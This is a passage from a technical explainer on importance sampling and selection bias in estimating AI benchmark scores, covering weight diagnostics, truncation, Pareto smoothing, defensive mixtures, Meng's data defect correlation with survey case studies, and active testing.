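At 2.8 million draws, the variance formula gives the always-passing model's score a standard deviation of 100 percentage points. But 99% of the mean squared weight comes from draws with 76 or more heads, which occur about once in 11 million draws. Nearly four in five runs of this size contain no such draws, and the estimates from those runs average 89%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone using the formula to plan for a standard deviation of 10 points would take 280 million draws.

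Even so, 3,700 draws are too few for a usable estimate here. The theorem gives the required sample size on a logarithmic scale, and with only 100 tosses the spread of the log weight is nearly half of L. The theorem is more informative for larger problems, because L grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the spread grows only with the square root of that number. For 1,000 tosses, exp(L) is about e⁸² and the variance criterion gives about e¹⁴⁸.

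### Minimum sample sizes from other divergences

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from a limit on how unequal weights can be. If n weights sum to 1, they are most unequal when one is 1 and the rest are 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of these weights from equal weights is log n, and the chi-square divergence is n − 1. If the target p is much further than this from the proposal q, n weighted samples cannot approximate it well. The minimum sample size is therefore roughly exp(D(p‖q)) using Kullback–Leibler divergence, or χ²(p‖q) using chi-square divergence.

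For the coin tosses, the two minimums are again about 3,700 and 2.8 million. They are consistent with the table because each applies to its own test functions. With fewer than about χ² samples, at least half of all runs get a substantially wrong answer either for the constant function or for the average weight over the target. Unlike the average weight, a success rate cannot depend heavily on extremely rare cases, because no single result exceeds 1. An evaluator who wants only a success rate can therefore often use fewer samples than the chi-square condition requires.

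Sanz-Alonso obtains much weaker conditions from two symmetric distances. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and the Hellinger distance compares the square roots of their probabilities. Both distances have a maximum value, so with tolerances of 10% the conditions never require more than about 7 and 110 samples, respectively, however different the distributions are. Because the distances are symmetric, they also cannot distinguish a proposal that is too narrow from one that is too wide.

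### Rare events

If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless. For such cases Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem, which requires the ratio of the estimate to the truth to be close to 1. The sample size is then about

exp(D(p_A‖q)),

where A is the rare event and p_A is the target restricted to it. When the proposal is the target itself, this equals one over the probability of A, or a billion draws. If half of the proposal's draws are failures, in the same mix as in deployment, it equals 2. How well the proposal matches the rest of the target makes no difference.

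Suppose we want the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal, exp(D(p_A‖q)) is about 5, and about 500 draws are enough for a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. Direct sampling would take more than 10¹⁸. (Chatterjee and Diaconis's 2015 text puts the probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and the required sample near 10²⁸, because an exponent in their approximation has the wrong sign.)

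### Why the estimated variance can look small

In practice nobody knows L or χ² for a complicated target, so people usually estimate the variance from the sample itself and stop when it is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound for the plain estimator. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance very probably falls below that tolerance, whatever the target and proposal. This sample size depends only on the tolerance, but a greater mismatch between target and proposal should require more samples. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because for a tolerance of 0.1 the proof guarantees only that this sample size is below about 10³⁰³.

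However, the same problem arises at realistic sample sizes. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the coin-toss example for the constant function with up to a million draws, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, giving a false picture of the actual error. In about two out of three runs of 1,000 draws, no draw has more than 66 heads. In those runs the estimate averages 22% instead of 100%, and the estimated standard deviation is typically 10 percentage points or less, while the true standard deviation is about 5,300 points. The estimated standard deviation is too small because the draws missing from these runs are the ones that would raise both it and the estimate.

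Sanz-Alonso's own results seem to contain an example of a misleading estimate. To compare the conditions for normal distributions, Sanz-Alonso estimated chi-square divergences by simulation with 100 million draws. When the target's centre was 3.5 standard deviations from the proposal's, the estimate gave a minimum sample size of about 10,000. The exact divergence is e^12.25 − 1, which gives about 170,000. The values that contribute most to the divergence lie about seven standard deviations from the proposal's centre, and even 100 million draws would almost certainly include none that far out.

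Chatterjee and Diaconis have no such proof for the self-normalised estimator, but it can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, one type of request makes up 5% of deployed use but only one in 10,000 items of the proposal. A random sample of 300 items from the proposal has a 97% chance of containing no requests of this type. In that case, every sampled item has the same weight, 0.95, so the effective sample size is 300. If the model fails every request of the missing type and passes all others, the estimate is 100% with an estimated variance of zero, while the true score is 95%.

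### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose an alternative test based on the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights. They average this share over repeated samples and treat the sample as large enough if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. When the sample is much too small, the largest weight usually dominates the sum. In the coin-toss simulation, with 500 repetitions at each sample size, the share was stable and correctly flagged the small samples as inadequate.

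The calculation needs only weights, so an evaluator with a large pool of items could repeat it without running the model again. An evaluator with a single fixed benchmark has only one value. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that single values vary a lot even in large samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an estimate is accurate only if the largest weight's share of the total is small on average, but they also give a counterexample in which this share is small and the estimate is still wrong. The proposal draws uniformly from N cases, and the target gives one of them slightly more than half of its probability. If N is a million, a sample of 1,000 almost certainly misses that case. The other weights are all equal, so the largest share is 0.001, well below the threshold, even though the sample omits more than half of the target's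 probability.

Vehtari and colleagues accept that an artificial example can fool their diagnostic too, but report seeing this in their simulations and applications only with very small samples. Benchmarks may be more vulnerable than the problems they studied, because when an evaluator assigns weights by type, all items of a type have the same weight, and the items present may not reveal that a heavily weighted type is missing.

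### Truncating the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) replaces every weight above a cutoff with the cutoff, and recommends √n as a general choice when the weights average 1. The estimate's variance is then at most E_p[f²]/√n, which is finite and shrinks as the sample grows, even if the original weights have infinite variance.

But truncation biases the estimate, always downwards for a success rate under the plain estimator. With 10,000 of the conversations above, the cutoff is 100, which affects only conversations longer than about 10,600 words, or one in 40,000. For a model that always succeeds, the truncated estimate is on average 0.25 percentage points too low, and its standard deviation is 1.4 points, compared with an infinite standard deviation without truncation.

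Truncation works much worse when most of the target lies beyond the cutoff. With 4,000 draws in the coin-toss example, the truncated estimate for the constant function averages 22%, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Most runs would be wrong even without truncation, but truncation also removes the occasional very large weight that might have alerted the evaluator to the error.

A lower cutoff reduces the variance further but increases the bias. In one of Ionides's simulations, a cutoff of n^(1/4) gave poor results in large samples because the bias eventually outweighed the variance. Ionides also suggests using the data to estimate the squared error at each possible cutoff, then choosing the cutoff with the lowest estimate. This method performed about as well as a cutoff of √n in the examples.

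### Pareto smoothing

Vehtari and colleagues find that truncation at √n is often too severe. Their method uses the pattern of the large weights to decide how far to adjust them:

1. Take the largest weights, either a fifth of the sample or 3√n of them, whichever is fewer. In a sample of 300 this is 51.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Its shape parameter, k, measures how slowly very large weights become rarer.
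3. Replace the selected weights, in order, by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, with the largest original weight as an upper limit.
4. Compute the self-normalised estimate with the new weights, and distrust it if the estimated k is too high.

The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5. Smoothed estimates remain usable somewhat beyond that point. Vehtari and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 for samples above about 2,000 and at 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) for smaller samples of size n, which is 0.60 when n is 300. Their rule of thumb for the minimum sample size is 10^(1/(1−k)), which gives about 2,200 at k = 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and 10 billion at 0.9. At 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, instead of the usual four times. Above 0.7, most of the error is bias, which the estimated variance does not include.

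Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods on exponential distributions with 1,000 simulations per setting. Smoothing always had a lower error than the raw weights. Truncation did slightly better than smoothing at intermediate sample sizes in one setting, where the target's mean was twice the proposal's, as in the conversation example. In that setting k is 0.5, and they think the √n cutoff happens to suit it perfectly. They found no other case in which truncation did better.

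A high estimated k can also indicate that the variance is finite but too large for the sample size. In another test, the target was a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions, and the proposal was a wider-tailed distribution that put an upper limit on the weights. In 1,024 dimensions that limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight a sample would contain. By 128 dimensions, all but a few of the 10,000 draws had weights of practically zero. The estimated k rose past 0.7 as the dimension grew, although the true k was below zero throughout. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the technique to methods that build up their weights over many steps.

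Smoothing helps little when weights depend only on a few types. On the equal-thirds benchmark, the 51 largest weights would all be 2.4, so there would be no tail to fit.

### Mixing the target into the proposal

Truncation and smoothing adjust the weights of items already in the sample, so neither can supply a missing type. A defensive mixture changes the sampling itself. With probability α the evaluator draws from the target, and otherwise from the original proposal. Every draw, whichever distribution it came from, then receives the weight

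p(x) / [αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)],

which can never exceed 1/α. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, trace to Tim Hesterberg's work of 1988 the resulting bound on the plain estimator's variance for a single draw:

(1/α)(σ_p² + (1 − α)μ²),

where σ_p² is the variance of a single direct draw. It follows from the variance formula by replacing every weight with 1/α.

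With α = 0.1, the type that makes up 5% of deployed use has a weight of 9.8 instead of 500, and 1 + χ² falls from 26 to 1.4. A sample of 300 now has a 78% chance of containing at least one request of this type. But the evaluator must be able to sample deployed requests and must know each sampled item's probability under both distributions.

A defensive mixture also makes an already good proposal less accurate. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% and the proposal draws only cases where it occurs, which with exact weights gives the right answer every time. If a tenth of 300 draws come from the target instead, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.9% of the true value. That is still far below the 57% for direct sampling, but He and Owen warn that in general a mixture can have a much larger variance than its best component alone.

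He and Owen describe a correction by Owen and Zhou that limits this loss. The ratio of each component's probability to the mixture's is known to average 1, so its deviation from 1 in the sample shows which component is overrepresented by chance. A regression on these ratios removes the part of the error that they explain. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is no larger than if the evaluator had kept only the draws from the best component, even if the evaluator doesn't know which one that is. In the 1% event example, the correction makes the estimate exact again. They also recommend fixing the number of draws from each component in advance, which can lower the variance but never raise it.

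*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) describes the protective component more generally as a heavy-tailed distribution that safeguards the estimate. It need not be the target, but the 1/α cap follows directly only when it is. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses proposals learned from data and mixed with a fixed distribution that covers every possible case. One term in its error bound is the error of the learned proposal divided by the fixed distribution's share δ, and another is δ/(1 − δ). A larger share therefore gives more protection against a badly learned proposal but wastes more draws when the proposal is good.

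## Unknown sampling probabilities: when the error is bias

Every method so far uses weights calculated from each item's probability of entering the sample. For most benchmarks, nobody recorded those probabilities, so people report the unweighted score. In a large sample, nearly all of that score's error is selection bias, and adding more items from the same source doesn't change the bias.

### The bias of an unweighted score

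The unweighted score averages E_q[f] over repeated samples from the proposal, while the true score is E_p[f]. The difference is

E_q[f] − E_p[f] = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · f(x)

= Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x) − 1] · f(x).

The ratio q/p is the inverse of the weight, and it measures how overrepresented a case is in the sample. Its average over the target is 1, which makes the last line a covariance over the target:

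bias = Cov_p(q/p, f).

A sample can therefore be very unrepresentative and still give the right score, as long as overrepresentation is unrelated to whether the model succeeds. Having far too many chemistry questions in a benchmark doesn't bias the score if the model is exactly as good at chemistry as at everything else.

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of q/p over the target is χ²(q‖p), so

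|bias| ≤ σ_f · √χ²(q‖p),

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the score over the target. If selection depends only on an item's type, σ_f can be replaced by the standard deviation of the types' success rates, which is smaller. The bias reaches this limit when success rises or falls in a straight line with q/p.

This divergence has p and q swapped relative to the one that determines the variance of a weighted estimate. χ²(p‖q) is large when the sample has too little of something common in the target, while χ²(q‖p) is large when the sample has too much of something rare in the target. Suppose half of a test set comes from deployed requests and half from a type that makes up one in 10,000 of them. With exact weights, the variance stays manageable because 1 + χ²(p‖q) is only about 2. But χ²(q‖p) is about 2,500, and a model that fails every request of the rare type and no others gets a raw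 score of 50% when its true score is 99.99%.

The earlier example of conversation lengths is the opposite case. Its weights have infinite variance, but χ²(q‖p) is only 1/3, so the unweighted error is bounded. The error can still be misleading, because a model that fails in every conversation above 5,000 words has a true score of 91.8% but a raw score of 99.3%, which makes its failure rate appear to be about a twelfth of the real one.

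The covariance formula assumes that every benchmark item could also occur in the target. An evaluator who can recognise items that never occur there can give them their correct weight, which is zero.

### A flattering sample

The model from the three-type example has success rates of 95% on routine requests, 70% on intermediate ones and 20% on hard ones. On a sample of 95% routine and 5% intermediate requests, with no hard ones, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 93.75%, compared with a true score of 87.5%. The table compares this sample with the equal-thirds benchmark.

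| | Equal-thirds benchmark | Flattering sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected raw score | 61.7% | 93.75% |
| Bias (percentage points) | −25.8 | +6.25 |
| χ²(q‖p), which limits the bias | 2.10 | 0.145 |
| Limit on the bias (percentage points) | 25.9 | 6.8 |
| χ²(p‖q), which governs the weighted variance | 0.995 | infinite |

The limits use the standard deviation of the types' success rates, which is 17.9 points. The flattering sample is much closer to deployed use than the benchmark is, by the measure that matters for an unweighted score. But the sample has no hard requests, so its distance from deployed use is infinite by the measure that matters for weighting.

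With 10,000 items, the flattering sample's score has a standard error of 0.24 points and a bias 26 times as large. The score on a simple random sample of m deployed requests has a variance of 0.109/m, which equals the flattering sample's expected squared error when m is about 28. The 10,000 items are therefore about as accurate as 28 random requests. A flattering sample of 300 items is already as accurate as 27, and adding more items can't raise the equivalent above about 28 because the bias doesn't shrink.

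More items make the reported uncertainty more misleading. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score contains the true score in about 29% of samples of 100 items, 2% of samples of 300, and almost no samples of 10,000.

This sample lowers the apparent failure rate by about six points, from 12.5% to 6.25%, which is half the true rate. When failures are rarer, the sample can miss all of them. A better model that failed on a fifth of hard requests and no others would have a failure rate of 1% in deployment and zero in this sample.

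### Bounds when a type is missing

If the evaluator knows each item's type and the target shares, reweighting can correct the balance between routine and intermediate requests. Together, these two types contribute 86.5 points to the true score, as on the earlier benchmark without hard items. Hard requests make up 5% of deployed use, so they contribute between 0 and 5 points, depending on how many the model gets right. The true score is therefore between 86.5% and 91.5%.

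The width of this range equals the target share of the missing type, regardless of the number of items. Each end also has sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.4 points for 10,000 items. The raw score of 93.75% is well above the range, so an evaluator could tell that it was too high without testing any hard requests.

Further assuming that the model does no better on hard requests than on intermediate ones lowers the upper end of the range to 90.0%. The self-normalised estimate of 91.1% depends on an assumption that is much harder to defend, that the model does as well on hard requests as on the rest. Testing the model on fifty hard requests drawn at random from deployment would be better than relying on any assumption, since the missing contribution could then be estimated with a standard error of about 0.3 points.

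All this depends on knowing that the hard type exists and how common it is.

### Meng's identity

The proposal q describes a random draw, but many samples did not come from one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error of a single actual sample, however it came about. Take a population of N cases, and let R be 1 for the n cases in the sample and 0 for all others. The average of R over the population is n/N, and the sample's average score is the population average of Rf divided by the population average of R. Subtracting the population's average score leaves

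error = Cov(R, f) / (n/N).

The covariance equals the correlation ρ between R and f, multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √[(n/N)(1 − n/N)], so

error = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and treats it as the measure of data quality. The square root measures data quantity, and σ, the standard deviation of the outcome over the population, measures the difficulty of the problem. This is the earlier covariance formula with a target that is uniform over the population. The ratio q/p is then N/n for cases in the sample and zero for the rest, and χ²(q‖p) is (N − n)/n.

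The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample whose recorded outcomes are correct. But we cannot estimate ρ from the sample, because R is always 1 there. Calculating ρ requires the population average, and anyone who has that can already find the error by subtracting it from the sample average.

In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and ρ² averages 1/(N − 1). Such a tiny correlation cancels the effect of N in the second factor, which is why 1,000 random respondents serve a large country about as well as a small one. Without random sampling, nothing guarantees that ρ will be this small. To find the effective sample size, Meng sets the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample of size m, which is about σ²/m when m is much smaller than N. This gives

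m ≈ n / [(N − n)ρ²].

The effective sample size used in the earlier sections depends only on the weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) points out that it therefore does not reflect any remaining selection bias. Meng's effective sample size, m, does reflect this bias. If ρ is 0.05 and the sample contains half of the population, m is 400, even if the population is the eligible voters of the United States in 2016 and half of it is about 115 million people.

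### Election polls

An election reveals the population average, so ρ can be calculated afterwards. Meng estimated that ρ, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump, was about −0.005 in 2016, using unweighted responses to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. Meng then roughly guessed that all the late polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If the same correlation applied to those polls, their combined raw answers would be about as accurate as those of 400 randomly chosen respondents.

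A small difference in response rates is enough to produce this bias. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of other voters do, a sample from an evenly split electorate will show 47.5% support for Trump. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million respondents is less than 0.07 percentage points. However, the pooled sample is hypothetical, and the pollsters' weights may have removed part of the bias.

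*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeats the analysis for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 people, matched to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The correlation for Trump was −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's data. Texas's 4,222 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 19 people, and Wyoming's 88 to a random sample of 17. These effective sample sizes are based on all respondents, including people who did not vote, so some of the error reflects turnout. The sizes are similar across states because the survey reached a similar fraction of the population in each.

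Chooi also used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's state vote shares, which cut their typical error from 13 to 5 points. The correction worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. Chooi cautions that the correction could be less useful if the survey changes its sampling. A benchmark evaluator could use a correlation from an earlier, similar case in the same way, but only if someone had measured the true score in that case.

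### The vaccine surveys

Official vaccination records also let researchers check large surveys against the truth, which is rarely possible. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
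|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10. The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys almost never did. But two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy.

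Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted on both and was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, which the Facebook survey also used. The wave's overestimate grew by 1 point to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points at the time. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore seems to come from how they recruited people. Axios-Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

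In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), members of the group that ran the Facebook survey, respond to an earlier version of the study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but object to judging its quality by the data defect correlation. They built the survey to detect trends and compare places. In a simulation, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to match the survey at ranking the states by vaccination rate. The earlier version of the study put the survey's effective sample size at 20, which is too few people to include one from every state.

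They also show that ρ can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. Suppose that half the population is twice as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond. The survey then overstates vaccination by a fifth throughout the campaign, giving 18% instead of 15% early on and 72% instead of 60% later, so the bias grows from 3 to 12 percentage points.

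Another objection is that Bradley and colleagues calculate ρ from the total error, which includes false answers. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculation would show a large data defect even though the selection was perfect. Reporting errors could also cancel selection errors and hide a bad selection.

Bradley and colleagues revised their paper a month after these objections appeared. They accept that ρ can rise under fixed response behaviour and that, when some answers are false, it is a general index of error rather than a true correlation. They define the effective sample size through the total squared error, so the figure of 10 remains valid whatever caused the error. On trends, they reply that both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model produces the same effect,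 with a real rise of 45 points, from 15% to 60%, appearing as 54. On rankings, they report that the rank correlation between the Facebook survey and the official state figures rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

The two sides' findings are compatible, because the same sample, including a benchmark, can be poor for estimating levels but useful for comparisons. The difference between two models' results is itself a score function, so the bias in their measured gap is the covariance between q/p and that difference. This bias is zero if the selection raises both models' scores equally. The second model in the earlier example, with success rates of 90%, 75% and 50%, scores 89.25% on the flattering sample. The first model still ranks ahead, as it should, but its lead is 4.5 points, more than twice the 1.75 points in deployment. On the equal-thirds benchmark, the ranking is wrong too.

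### The identity applied to machine-learning test sets

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply Meng's identity to test sets for image classifiers. Their population is every image a model could be asked to classify, and they conclude that no test set will be large enough to give a reliable estimate of accuracy.

They begin with the case in which nothing is known about how the test set was selected. Meng shows that if half the population has each outcome, ρ² cannot exceed n/(N − n) for samples smaller than half the population. With this limit, the identity allows a typical error as large as σ, or 50 percentage points, for a test set of any size. They then suppose that the test set contains half the population and that ρ² is about 0.01, which makes the typical error at most 5 points. From this they infer that an error of at most 5 points requires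 sampling at least half the population, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images from a population of 10²⁰.

The inference requires ρ to stay at 0.1 as the test set shrinks from half the population to a realistic size, which is impossible. For a test set of a million images from a population of 10²⁰, the limit that Goldman and Tsotsos quote keeps ρ below about one in ten million. If ρ were 0.1, the error would be 0.1 × 10⁷ × 0.5 = 500,000, even though every score lies between 0 and 1.

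In a small test set, ρ depends on the sampling fraction as well as on the selection. The flattering sample of 10,000 items has a ρ of about 0.006 if the population is 10 million requests and about 0.000000002 if it is 10²⁰. Its bias is 6.25 points in both cases, because the bias depends on q/p, which does not change with the size of the population. If no kind of request is over- or underrepresented by more than 10%, χ²(q‖p) is at most 0.01 and the bias is at most 5 points. A few hundred items could meet this condition for a population of any size.

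A stable ρ is more plausible in the surveys Meng had in mind. If each person's chance of responding depends only on their views, a larger population yields a proportionally larger sample and ρ stays about the same. The bias then grows with √N relative to the error of a random sample of the same size. Developers don't enlarge their benchmarks in proportion to the number of possible requests, so this law doesn't imply that a larger population leads to a larger bias.

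A narrower argument, without the claim about half the population, is sound. Evaluators cannot detect a test set's bias from the test set alone, collecting more images in the same way will not remove it, and ruling out a large bias requires an assumption. Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. A hospital could test a model on every X-ray it took in a year, which would be close to a random sample of its future X-rays if these change little. Treating the same images as a random sample for neighbouring hospitals requires the further assumption that their X-rays are similar.

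### What estimated weights can repair

Weights estimated from features such as topic, length or language can remove the bias completely if the two conditions given earlier hold, coverage and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) study this setting in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*.

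To show what can go wrong, Kawano and colleagues split each outcome into a part that the features predict, m(x), and a remainder, e. Let π be a case's probability of entering the sample and w its estimated weight, scaled so that the weights in the sample add up to the population size N. The bias is then

Cov(πw, m(x)) + Cov(πw, e).

If w is proportional to 1/π, then πw is constant and both terms are zero. If the features are incomplete, the weights may remove the first term but not the second, for example when a benchmark's questions are unusually easy within each topic.

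Selecting items by whether the model succeeded on them is worse. Suppose a benchmark starts as a large random sample of deployed requests, on which the model scores 87.5%. An editor then checks only the items the model failed for faulty questions, and discards half of those items although they are no worse than the rest. The score rises to 93.3%. Reweighting the remaining items by type lowers it only to 92.0%, because the editor has raised the success rate within every type. The warning signs from the earlier sections are absent, since every type is present, no weight exceeds 1.6, and the effective sample size by the usual rule is 99% of the number of items.

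Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, distinguish two kinds of missing data. If the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed data, the analyst can correct for it. If it also depends on the missing values, the mechanism is "non-ignorable", and the analyst needs outside knowledge to correct for it. In the example, a record that the editor had discarded half of the failures would be enough, because counting each remaining failure twice restores the score to 87.5%. Reporting only the best of several results is also selection on the outcome, and weights based on item features don't correct for that either.

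According to Goldman and Tsotsos, weighting a non-random sample requires coverage, recorded features that determine each item's chance of inclusion, and a good reference sample that shows how common those features are in the target. For images, they worry most about the reference sample, because random samples of the target are rare. A company with logs of its model's use can more easily get such a sample, although the logs cover only its own past users.

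### How errors in the weights enter the score

Multiplying the proposal by estimated weights and rescaling gives a new distribution, p̂, which would equal the target if the weights were exact. The weighted score estimates the average over p̂, so in a large sample the bias that remains is

Cov_p(p̂/p, f).

This is the covariance formula from the start of the section, with p̂ in place of q. Errors in the weights bias the score only to the extent that they are correlated with success. Suppose the evaluator of the equal-thirds benchmark believes deployed requests are 83% routine, 15% intermediate and 2% hard, when the true shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The weighted score is 89.75%, which is 2.25 points too high, and adding more items to the benchmark would not reduce this error.

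If the error in the shares comes only from a limited sample of logs, it is easy to quantify. When the shares are estimated by classifying 400 random deployed requests by type, their sampling error contributes a standard error of 0.9 points to the score. For a benchmark with 100 items of each type, this raises the total standard error from 1.9 to 2.1 points. Getting better weights this way usually takes little work, because nobody has to mark the model's answers to the logged requests.

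Rare items are a greater problem, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in it. In the earlier example, one type made up 5% of deployed use but only one in 10,000 items of the proposal, so its weight was 500. If the evaluator estimates its frequency in the proposal at one in 20,000, the weight becomes 1,000, and the plain estimator treats the type as 10% of deployed use. Meng notes that statisticians have proposed many ways to trim or shrink such weights, but that none makes the correlation nearly as small as random sampling does.

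Even accurate weights increase the quantity factor in Meng's identity, because unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data. For a small sample from a large population, weights as unequal as those of the equal-thirds benchmark multiply this factor by about √2. Weighting then reduces the actual error only if it cuts the data defect correlation by more than about 30%. Weighting easily does so in that example, but weights based on features unrelated to success might not.

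When the features are continuous, the evaluator has to estimate the ratio p/q. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, do this with unlabelled samples from both distributions. They first estimate the ratio of the target to a mixture of target and proposal, which has an upper limit, as the weights of a defensive mixture do. Then they truncate the estimate and convert it back into p/q. This conversion magnifies errors when the weight is large. In an equal mixture, weights of 99 and 199 correspond to ratios of 1.98 and 1.99, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated ratio can double the weight.

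Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges, and that the accuracy of the ratio governs the accuracy of the final result. Their theorems are about fitting a prediction rule, not scoring a finished model, and they assume weights with finite variance, which excludes the example of conversation lengths. The theorems also require the number of unlabelled samples to grow as a power of the number of labelled cases.

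Zhang and colleagues deal with unstable weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the weights and a power of 1 applies them fully. Their method averages over several values in between. They too are fitting a prediction rule. In a score estimate, a partial correction leaves some of the bias. On the equal-thirds benchmark, for example, taking the square root of every weight gives a self-normalised score of 77.4%, between the raw 61.7% and the true 87.5%.

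An evaluator can also protect against errors in the weights by predicting the results. The evaluator fits a model on the benchmark that predicts success from an item's features, averages its predictions over deployed requests, and adds the weighted average of its prediction errors on the benchmark. Kawano and colleagues call such estimators doubly robust, because the bias can be small if either the weights or the predictions are accurate. For each kind of request, the bias is the relative error in the weight multiplied by the error in the predicted success rate. If no weight is off by more than 20% and no predicted rate by more than 5 points, the bias is at most 1 point. The guarantee fails for the editor's benchmark, because the predictions and their corrections both come from items the editor selected based on their results.

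## Experiments that sample benchmark items with recorded probabilities

Researchers have also sampled items from existing benchmarks, mainly to save money, and recorded the probability of selecting each item. Running a large model on thousands of items is expensive, and so is paying experts to label the correct answers. If a few hundred well-chosen items give nearly the same score as the whole benchmark, the evaluator can skip the rest.

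The target in these experiments is the full set of benchmark items, called the pool, with every item counting equally. The score function is usually a loss, which is higher for worse answers. For a language model it is often the logarithmic loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

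### How active testing works

Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced active testing in 2021. It relies on a surrogate, a second and usually cheaper model that predicts the missing labels:

1. The surrogate gives a probability to each possible answer to each item in the pool.
2. From these probabilities, the evaluator computes the tested model's expected loss on each item. This is high where the surrogate is unsure of the answer or disagrees with the tested model.
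3. The evaluator draws one of the remaining items, with probability proportional to its expected loss, and records that probability.
4. An expert labels the item, which reveals the actual loss.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the labelling budget runs out, perhaps updating the surrogate along the way, and then computes a weighted average of the losses.

The best proposal for the plain weighted estimator is proportional to the quantity being averaged, so a surrogate that predicted every loss exactly would give the exact average after a single label. The weights have to correct for the mistakes that real surrogates make and account for sampling without replacement, which avoids labeling the same item twice.

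Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived suitable weights for a related problem, choosing which training examples to label. Let the pool contain N items, of which the evaluator labels M. If the item drawn at step m had probability q_m and loss ℓ_m, their Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE) is

(1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, with

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1].

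At step m, N − m + 1 items remain, so a uniform draw has q_m = 1/(N − m + 1) and a weight of exactly 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, an item drawn first with five times the uniform probability has a weight of 0.28, and one drawn first with a fifth of that probability has a weight of 4.6. With a budget of 500, these weights are 0.60 and 3.0. Both equal 1 when the evaluator labels the whole pool, because the sample then includes every item and needs no correction.

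### Why the estimate stays unbiased

The probabilities at each step can depend on all the labels so far. To see why this causes no bias, consider an estimate made at step m alone:

a_m = (1/N) · [ℓ_m/q_m + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_{m−1})].

The second part is the total loss on items already drawn, which the evaluator knows. Given those draws, ℓ_m/q_m averages to the total loss on the remaining items, by the same cancellation as in the plain weighted estimator. The sum of the two parts therefore averages to the total loss of the pool, and a_m averages to the pool's mean loss whatever the earlier draws were. This requires only that the evaluator set the probabilities before seeing the next label and give every remaining item some chance of selection. Leaving out the second part would cause bias, because later draws exclude the items already drawn.

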